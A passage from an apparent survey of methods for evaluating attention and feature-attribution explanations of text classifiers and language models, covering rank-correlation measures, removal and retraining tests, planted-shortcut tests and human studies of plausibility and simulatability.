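The other measures all give more weight than tau to agreement on the top two words. But overlap and RBO are above zero even for unrelated rankings, so a value such as 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. The choice of RBO's parameter p can also change which of two rankings scores higher. With p = 0.9, a ranking that reverses the top three words scores higher than one that agrees on only the top two, but with p = 0.5 it scores much lower.

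Top-k overlap requires a choice of k, and it always reaches 1 when k equals the length of the text. Kamp and colleagues warn that a low k leaves out important tokens, while a high k adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) can also be higher for longer lists. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compared two explanation methods for tree-based models and found a median RBO of 0.77 over all features, 0.65 over the top five and 0.61 over the top three.

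One solution is to let k, the number of top-scoring tokens compared, vary. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) select each token whose score is above the text's average and higher than both its neighbours' scores. On an inference task with DistilBERT, this rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Agreement between integrated gradients and the other methods rose compared with a fixed k of 4. But longer lists overlap more by chance, and the rule brought no improvement over fixed values above 5.

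Measures that count only tokens in exactly the same position can be too strict. If one method's top five tokens are A, B, C, D and E and another's are F, A, B, C and D, they share four tokens but none in the same position, so Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement would be zero. Their low values for news texts, mostly under 0.1, partly reflect this strictness. When the top 11 tokens are compared in texts of about 44 words, unrelated rankings would score only about 0.02.

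Jain and Wallace foresaw another difficulty with top-k lists: two methods may select different tokens. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) gives every item missing from a top-k list the rank k + 1. But two lists of five with no items in common then have a tau-b of −0.71, as if one method had nearly reversed the other's order.

No single measure avoids all these problems, so it makes sense to report several. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), for example, reports Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau and RBO.

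### Does noise explain attention's low correlations?

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower tau, but argued that this noise should lower every correlation equally. In their BiLSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated much better with each other than either did with attention. Attention also correlated better with leave-one-out scores in models that processed each word separately than in the BiLSTMs. If noise alone lowered tau, neither difference should appear.

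The reply rebuts the claim that noise explains everything, but it relies on the assumption that the order of the unimportant words is equally noisy in every comparison. Deleting a word with little influence changes the output only slightly, and a gradient can predict small changes fairly well. Gradients and leave-one-out scores may therefore rank the unimportant words similarly. There is no such reason to expect attention to match them, though in the models that process words separately, attention is a factor in every word's gradient, however unimportant the word.

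In an extreme case, attention and leave-one-out might agree on the top two of 20 words and be unrelated on the rest, which gives an expected tau of 0.19. If gradients ordered the other 18 words exactly as leave-one-out does but put the top two in random positions, their expected tau would be 0.81, even though only attention identified the two words that matter most. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree strongly with other measures on the top words alone.

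Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM results give Jain and Wallace better support. On SST-2, LIME and integrated gradients correlated at 0.50, while attention correlated at no more than 0.14 with any of the five other methods. LIME deletes words and integrated gradients adds up gradients, so similar calculations alone don't explain their agreement. When methods this different agree, they are a reasonable reference, and attention is clearly measuring something else.

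A low correlation might be partly due to the signs of the scores. A word that counts strongly against the prediction goes to the bottom of a ranking by signed scores, but it may have one of the highest attention weights. If positive and negative scores are equally common and similar in size, ranking the same method's scores by signed value and by absolute value gives two rankings with a tau of about zero. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by using absolute values.

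The defence is much weaker on transformers because the other attribution methods don't agree with one another either. On DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues found that these methods agreed even less with one another than with attention. On the Quora data, DeepLIFT correlated at 0.23 with attention rollout and at 0.003 with LIME. Anyone who rejects attention for its low correlations would have to reject LIME for the same reason.

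### Agreement with an unvalidated method

Even when two explanations disagree about important words, the correlation cannot show which is wrong unless other evidence has already validated one of them. On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put 47.5% of token pairs in opposite orders when explaining DistilBERT. If there were one correct ranking, the two methods' errors would add up to at least 47.5% of all pairs. Their correlations with that ranking could then average no more than about 0.52, though one of them could still match it perfectly.

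Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings could be equally faithful, because each may capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. They ask, for example, which of two contradictory words should count as more important in an inference task. In the review with "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", leave-one-out ranks "slow" first and Shapley values rank it last, and both rankings are correct for what each method measures.

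*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It also reports preliminary evidence from DistilBERT, where 14.5% of adjacent token pairs changed order across fine-tuned versions of the model when ranked by average attention. This instability makes rankings harder to rely on, but it does not rule out a correct ranking for one fixed model.

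High correlations can be misleading too, because related methods share much of their calculation. For this reason, Neely and colleagues excluded pairs such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP from their averages. Krishna and colleagues found that, on news texts, gradient-based methods correlated better with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. A new method can therefore score well because it resembles the method chosen for comparison.

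A model can be trained so that explanations of it agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that those two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. The researchers chose this loss partly because it might make the model more nearly linear, and many attribution methods give similar scores for such models. The training changed only the model, so the explanation methods had not improved. The researchers also say that agreement does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

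### Correlation with measured effects

A rank correlation is more informative when it compares an explanation with the effect of changing the input than when it compares two explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses "agreement" to mean that scores predict the observed effects of interventions within a set tolerance. The linear datamodeling score in the work on learned attention coefficients also compares predicted effects with measured ones.

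Leave-one-out is an attribution method, but it also measures how much deleting a word changes the output. Apart from the problems with tau, Jain and Wallace's comparison with leave-one-out scores is therefore a sound test of whether attention predicts the effects of deleting single words. Abnar and Zuidema's comparison with blank-out is a similar test, and it gives better evidence for rollout than their comparison with gradients.

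*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that explanation methods can agree with each other and still miss the direction of a feature's effect. The study compared scores for 116 features, or patterns of activity inside a language model, with the effects measured by intervening on them. In the part that used a linear model, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method produced the same results. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the correlation with direction was −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Comparing the methods only with each other would not have revealed this.

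Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that removal tests are not neutral either. Measuring the effect of removing words is itself an attribution method, they argue, so such tests still measure the similarity of two methods. They compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier by changing the 20% of words that each ranked highest and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability:

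- When they deleted the words, leave-one-out did best, with a fall of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word.
- When they replaced the words with others that BERT considered likely, Marg did best, with 0.39 against 0.38 for leave-one-out.
- HEDGE, which scores a span of text by padding the other words, came last in both tests but first when they padded the words that each method ranked as unimportant.

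These results show that a removal test cannot establish faithfulness in general, but it does measure how the model responds to a particular change. If deleting the highlighted words lowers the probability by 0.54 on average, the explanation has identified words that matter under deletion, regardless of what happens when they are replaced. Anyone reporting the result has to state which change was tested, and a user has to decide whether that change is relevant.

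The choice of test also needs a justification. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that three common behavioural criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The right criterion depends on what the explanation is meant to show and what it is for.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely and colleagues suggest using human judgments of whether explanations match intuition, together with other diagnostic measures. These judgments would test plausibility, so they could not replace a test of the model's behaviour.

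### Where agreement is still useful

Rank correlation is good for checking whether a calculation is stable. *XU-RS* (2026) repeats its attributions with different random seeds and with each set of reference inputs left out in turn. It requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the resulting rankings of text sections. It states that this checks only repeated calculations, not whether the attributions explain meaningful evidence.

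*Contrast-CAT* (2025) uses tau to check whether an explanation depends on the prediction. It compares a method's token rankings for different predicted classes, and a lower correlation is better. Raw attention and rollout scored close to 1, so their heatmaps were nearly the same for every class, while several gradient-based methods scored below 0.05. The test can detect explanations that barely change with the class, but passing it is not enough, because random scores would also pass.

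Correlation can also show whether a practitioner's choice of method matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe consensus as a sanity check, because the choice matters less if all the methods give similar rankings. Neely and colleagues point out that low agreement means two methods are not interchangeable, even if both are called SHAP. They also make an exception for artificial tasks with a known correct ranking, where correlation with that ranking does measure accuracy.

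There is only weak evidence that disagreement might also warn of unreliable predictions. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* compares a language model's ranking of clinical features with SHAP's ranking for a separate tree-based model, and measures disagreement as 1 − τ. Adding examples to the prompt raised the language model's accuracy from 49% to 68%, but disagreement fell only from 1.54 to 1.40. Adding SHAP information instead of examples cut disagreement to 0.88 but raised accuracy only to 52%, perhaps because the language model copied SHAP's ranking without making better use of the data.

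## Which tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour?

A correlation between two explanations can't show that either one is faithful, so researchers also test explanations against the model. Most of these tests remove words and measure how the output changes. Others plant a word that the model must use and check whether the explanation highlights it. Attention's results depend on which removal test is used, and the main study of planted words did not include attention.

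### Removing the highlighted words

Two common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. Both start from p, the model's probability for the class it predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means the model lost confidence without the highlighted words. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the model is about as confident with only the highlighted words as with the full text.

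Suppose a classifier predicts with probability 0.90 that the review "an awful, dreadful and slow film" is negative. The table compares three possible heatmaps, with invented probabilities.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "awful", "dreadful" | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
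| "film" | 0.91 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

"Awful" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "dreadful" still supports the negative label after "awful" is removed. A heatmap that highlighted the whole review would have a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so a fair comparison must fix the number of highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

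They tested attention on seven datasets. Their models had a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, so the weights don't come from a transformer's attention heads. These measures remove words from the input and run the model again on the shortened text, unlike the tests that set attention weights to zero inside the model. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
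|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.00 / −0.02 | 0.05 / −0.14 | 0.01 / −0.13 | 0.00 / −0.03 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.03 / −0.15 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Movie reviews | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.33 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.12 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.21 / −0.08 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
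| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.08 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.22 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.08 / 0.49 |

Attention scored lower on comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and it clearly beat random scores only on movie reviews. It did better on sufficiency, slightly beating gradients on five datasets, although it did worse than random on e-SNLI. LIME did best overall, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores from the model's outputs on texts with words deleted.

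Researchers still use both measures on language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applied them to LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while removing up to 16 of each model's attention layers. Accuracy often changed little. For example, Llama-2's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 76.3% to 74.2% after eight attention layers were removed. But the faithfulness scores often got worse, and fluctuated even where accuracy was stable.

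A worse score after such a change need not mean that the explanation method is less accurate. A model that starts with a probability of 0.6 can lose at most 0.6, and a model that relies on many words will lose little when any few of them are removed. Comprehensiveness is therefore safer for comparing explanations of one model than for comparing models. In their study of random labels, Kamp and colleagues cite a similar puzzle from Heyen and colleagues (2024), in which LIME scored as more faithful on a larger model by other measures but not by comprehensiveness.

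Sufficiency scores are also hard to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) computed them for words that people had marked as the reason for a label. BERT's scores were mostly positive, meaning it was usually more confident with the full text. ModernBERT's were negative overall, meaning it was generally more confident with only the marked words. The score therefore depends on whether the rest of the text supports the prediction or interferes with it. Good sufficiency scores also did not predict that training a model to attend to the marked words would improve its performance.

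### Unfamiliar texts

The main objection to removal tests is that deleting words produces text unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting half the words of a review can leave a string such as "awful and film", and a classifier trained on whole reviews may respond to it erratically. If the probability falls, the score doesn't show whether the cause was the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

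Comparing a method with random removal helps, since random removal also breaks sentences, but it isn't conclusive. Deleting a verb may do more damage than deleting an adverb, so a method that favours verbs could beat random removal without identifying the model's evidence. Replacing words with a mask token may not solve this problem either. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens found that masking and deletion gave similar sufficiency scores, but both kinds of text can differ from the model's training data.

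### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train a new model on the damaged texts. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and score the tokens of every text in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token.
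3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those for randomly masked texts.

If the scores identify important tokens, performance should fall faster when the test masks the highest-scoring tokens than when it masks random ones. But some texts contain more than one clue to the label, such as "The movie is great. I really liked it." After the test masks "great", a new model trained on the masked text can learn the label from "liked", and its performance stays high even if the explanation of the original model was perfect.

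Madsen and colleagues therefore proposed a recursive version, which scores the remaining tokens again with each retrained model before masking more. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so that the next round masks it too. They checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same useful information. The recursive test matched the ideal order of removal, unlike the original test.

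Madsen and colleagues then compared attention with gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients on BiLSTM classifiers for eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets. They also tested the three gradient-based methods on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. No method was consistently better than the others, and each one's faithfulness depended on the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as gradients and was rarely worth the extra computation. Attention gave sparser heatmaps, which they see as a reason to prefer it where it is equally faithful.

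This result is more favourable to attention than the comprehensiveness result, but it describes a series of retrained models. A retrained model may pick up evidence that the original ignored, and the test then measures what the dataset contains, not what the original model used. The masks could also reveal the label, for instance if a method tends to mask the ends of negative reviews and the beginnings of positive ones.

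The amount of retraining is a further obstacle. Masking 10% to 90% in steps of 10 requires nine retrained models per method, or 45 with the five random seeds that Madsen and colleagues used. They consider the test difficult to apply to large language models.

### Training models to expect missing words

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the model on texts with masked tokens before the test begins, so that masked texts resemble its training data. The test then masks the top-scoring tokens, recomputes the scores and masks more, as in the recursive version of ROAR, but without retraining the model. A separate check at each step establishes whether the masked text still resembles the training data. Because the test needs no retraining, it also works on a single text.

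*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 by the company Guide Labs, makes this remedy a requirement. For an explanation to count as faithful, its scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the developers must also have trained the model on those interventions or explicitly regularised it for them. By this standard, deleting words from the input of an ordinary language model can't establish faithfulness, however large the effect.

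Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet the standard. The model learns by restoring masked tokens, with anything from none to all of a text masked, so masked inputs are a normal part of its training. It scores tokens by leave-one-out, replacing the omitted token with a mask. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

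Each of these measurements is more meaningful if the model saw masks during training. Even then, leave-one-out scores underrate words with overlapping meanings, such as "awful" and "dreadful", because masking one leaves the other in place. The scores match the effect of masking a single token by definition, so the informative test is whether they also predict the effect of masking several tokens at once.

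The requirement may also be too strict, because a user whose real inputs are often incomplete may want to know how an ordinary model responds to them. That response is weaker evidence about why the model gave its answer to the complete text. Training on masks prepares the model only for masks, so it doesn't validate a test that swaps one sentence for another.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

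Decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time, take a lot of compute to retrain, and most were not trained with mask tokens. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a gentler way to remove tokens from these models' input. Their test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's importance score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It then compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after this change.

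Huang and Chan found that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and last-layer attention kept 17. As a result, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and attention got 0.052 (higher is better on this version of the measure).

To fix this, Huang and Chan choose a target share of tokens, π, and raise each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal π. For example, if three tokens score 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test keeps 1.1 tokens on average. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the test keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

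When the amount of text was equalised, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency for both a Llama and a Mistral model on all five datasets. Its average sufficiency scores were 0.49 and 0.46, close to the best methods' scores of 0.51 and 0.47. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores in only seven of the ten comparisons.

Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead over attention, 0.92 to 0.77, depends on a single dataset, BoolQ. The BoolQ scores on that model were between 1.6 and 2.4, far higher than those for any other dataset. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.55 for their method and 0.57 for attention.

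Equalising the amount of text makes comparisons between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural text. They also found that methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was supposed to remain, and they could not tell whether the explanations or the loss of context caused the poor results below that level.

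### Planting a word that the model must use

A test can avoid damaging the text if the researchers already know which words matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by adding a shortcut to the training data, a simple rule that gives away the label. They used three kinds:

- a single token, where "#0" or "#1" indicates the label
- a token in context, where "#0" or "#1" counts only if another special token is also present
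- an ordered pair, where both tokens are present and the first one determines the label

The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a real dataset and add 20% more examples, made by inserting shortcut tokens into existing texts and setting the label by the rule.
2. Train one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
3. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut.
4. Apply each explanation method to the first model and check whether the shortcut tokens come top.

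Step 3 confirms that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained on the mixture classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly. Models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

The table shows precision on SST2, a set of short film reviews. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top, counting only the top one token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

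| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of its entries | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
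| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one model can be among the worst for the other. Input times gradient found the single token every time in the LSTM but only 29% of the time in BERT. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of two planted tokens. On a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have to read the LSTM's top 26 tokens on average to find both tokens of the context rule.

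Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of a token's gradient to get one number, instead of taking the gradient vector's length, cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 for the single-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, had found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

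A planted shortcut is the clearest available check on whether a method can find a decisive word, but ordinary texts seldom have a decisive word. The test doesn't show how well a method ranks ten words that each contribute a little, or whether it can find a rule that isn't about particular words, such as overlap between two sentences. Madsen and colleagues regard it as the most valid of the earlier tests, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with planted words. Success with one planted word is also a poor guide to success with two. On IMDB reviews, input times gradient scored 1.00 on the LSTM's single-token rule but 0.35 on the token-in-context rule.

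Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, and each of their results comes from a single training run. Their conclusions are also limited to LSTMs and BERT on two-class English tasks.

More recently, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested explanations of models that reason in several steps. They checked whether the explanations covered the parts of a prompt known to be needed for the answer, and also tested faithfulness. They object to methods that count only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Suppose an intermediate step accounts for 90% of the influence on an answer and sentence B of the prompt accounts for 10%, and the intermediate step depends entirely on sentence A. Counting only direct influence assigns A nothing, while tracing the influence back through the intermediate step assigns 90%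 to A and 10% to B.

The method does this for all generated tokens, much as attention rollout does for layers. It can start from any attribution method's scores. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, it improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. Like rollout, it works only with non-negative scores, so it discards evidence against an output.

### Batteries of diagnostics

Instead of relying on one test, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured five properties:

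- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- confidence indication, or how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by masking 0% to 100% of the tokens in order of importance
- rationale consistency, or whether models with similar internal activity for a text also get similar explanations for it
- dataset consistency, which makes the same comparison between different texts in one model

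They rescaled each property to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged the results. The table gives these averages for two of their three model types. The tasks are inference (e-SNLI), film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. As in the previous table, "length" and "mean" are two ways of reducing a vector to one number.

| Method | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
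|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Gradient, length | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Input times gradient, length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Replacing one token with zeros | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
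| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

LIME was the best method for BERT on e-SNLI but did worse than random scores for the LSTM on film reviews. Across all nine combinations of model and task, four methods came first. Atanasova and colleagues recommended gradient-based methods because these were always first or second, but they did not test attention.

The mean version of input times gradient, which averages the entries of the product, ranks tokens in the same order as the version Bastings and colleagues used in the planted-word study. Both studies found that the method did badly on BERT, so this result supports theirs.

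The averages are harder to trust. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.52 and sampled Shapley values 0.48, so a high average there is not good evidence of faithfulness. One of the five properties, agreement with people, measures plausibility. Atanasova and colleagues found that models whose explanations scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily score well on agreement with people, so averaging the two can hide a weakness in either. Anyone using tests like these to choose a method should look at the individual properties first.

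### What each test assumes

| Test | A good explanation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Its top words change the prediction when removed and preserve it when kept | The model treats fragments much as it treats whole texts |
| Recursive removal with retraining | Performance falls faster than with random masking | Retrained models rely on the same evidence as the original |
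| Removal in a model trained on masks | Performance falls faster than with random masking | The model in use had this training, and masking is the change of interest |
| Removal with equal amounts of text | Keeping or removing important tokens has a large effect at every level of π | Scores work as probabilities, and a vector of zeros means "absent" |
| Planted shortcut | The planted tokens come top | A method that finds planted words also finds ordinary evidence |
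| Battery of diagnostics | High scores on several properties | Each property is relevant to the intended use |

These assumptions can change which method scores better. LIME scored higher than gradients on comprehensiveness in six of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets, but gradients found planted words more reliably than LIME when the model was BERT. The studies used different models, so the choice of test may not be the only reason their results differ, but LIME's design would lead us to expect its advantage under deletion.

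A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a stray token can plant a similar one and see which explanation method finds it. A user who wants to know whether an answer depended on a certain paragraph can test this more directly by removing the paragraph, preferably leaving a text that is complete and natural. Deleting a whole paragraph usually leaves readable prose, so the objection that removal gives the model unfamiliar input is weaker here than when scattered words are deleted.

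## What can people do with attention-based explanations?

Neely and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several explanation methods and have people judge whether the results fit human intuition for the intended use. Their example is a social media post that a model has removed as misinformation. When the user appeals, a moderator has to read the whole post to find out why the model flagged it. Highlights could direct the moderator to the problematic part.

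The main objection is that fit with intuition measures plausibility, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. A model can also be right for reasons people wouldn't guess. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews with almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. In one review, the highlights linked the words "My" and "family" to the fake class. People judging by intuition might reject those highlights even if they accurately describe a pattern that predicts fake reviews.

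A heatmap can also look sensible without showing why the model made a mistake. Suppose a post quotes a false claim about vaccines in order to correct it, and the model removes the post because of the website it links to. A heatmap that highlights the false claim would look more reasonable than one that highlights the link, so a panel relying on intuition would choose the wrong method.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, found that plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. They had language models classify texts in four languages, copy out the words that served as evidence, and explain the decision either in the text's own language or in English. On an inference task with the model Qwen2.5-7B, asking for explanations in English instead of Bengali raised the overlap between the copied words and human annotations from 0.38 to 0.51. For Hindi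 texts, masking the copied words changed 72% of predictions when the explanation was in Hindi, but only 46% when it was in English. Accuracy stayed almost the same. However, overlap fell for Chinese, and both measures got worse in hate speech detection.

### When plausibility is the right target

Plausibility is a reasonable target when a person makes the decision and the highlights only have to lead them to the relevant evidence. For example, a moderator handling an appeal has to decide whether a post breaks the rules. Highlighting the false claim in the post saves the moderator time even if the model's output depended on something else.

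*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of help with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged passages, such as the group under attack and the dehumanising comparison. Seeing the policy rule did not affect moderators' speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without a significant change in accuracy.

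Calabrese and colleagues took these tags from a dataset of human annotations because the best available system was too inaccurate, and they deliberately gave 10% of the posts wrong explanations. Since no model produced the tags, they couldn't be faithful to any model's reasoning, but they were still useful. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower, though those three had all seen the tagged posts first and may still have been getting used to the material.

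Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to assess or repair the model. If moderators report recurring errors to developers, or the platform tells users why the model removed their posts, a convincing highlight on words the model didn't rely on does harm.

### Rating explanations

Studies with people can measure how highly participants rate an explanation, how much it helps them predict the model's output, or how well they do a real task with it. Ratings are the easiest of these to collect but the hardest to interpret.

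In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a label for each article, and the interface highlighted words in the abstract according to the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over heads. The experts' average ratings of the highlighted words were around 3 at most on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the model's stated probability much higher, with averages above 4.

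The ratings also depended on how the interface displayed the weights. For systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75. A low rating can therefore reflect a poor display as well as uninformative weights. The suggested labels were also accurate, with an F1 of 0.97 on test data, so the highlights could add little. The study had only five experts, which makes it weak evidence about attention in general.

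*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users adjust the explanation themselves. It computes SHAP scores for whatever pieces of text they select, from single words to whole paragraphs. It also plots how the output changes as the highest-scoring pieces are removed, which gives users some protection against regrouping words until the heatmap looks right. Ten participants made explanations with the tool, and four experts then compared each one with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts chose the human-made version as the most helpful of the three 64% of the time, compared with 28% and 8% for the automatic methods.

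The experts were supposed to choose the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning, but the study did not check whether they understood the model better afterwards. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* and found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. On film reviews, raising an explanation's rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in how often people correctly predicted the model's output. A modest link is still possible, but ratings can't replace a test of what people learn.

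### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. Hase and Bansal measured it as follows:

1. Participants study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. Without looking back, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
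4. They predict the output for the same new inputs again.

The predictions in step 2 are the no-explanation control. Without them, a score of 70% in step 4 wouldn't show that the explanations helped, because people might reach 70% just from seeing examples. The control isn't perfect, since participants also get a second look at the examples in step 3. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much the second look helps.

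Participants don't see explanations of the new inputs, because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME's display, for instance, includes the predicted probability. Even a plain heatmap with "awful" in the darkest colour suggests a negative prediction to someone who knows nothing about the model.

The choice of test inputs matters too. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who always gives the true label will predict its output 90% of the time without learning anything about it. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each class, so this strategy would score 50%.

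In a second version of the test, participants see an input with its prediction and explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version. One film review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model rated it positive. LIME attributed the prediction mostly to "funny" and "moment". The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. For this review, participants got three of six answers right before they saw LIME or one other kind of explanation, and five of six afterwards.

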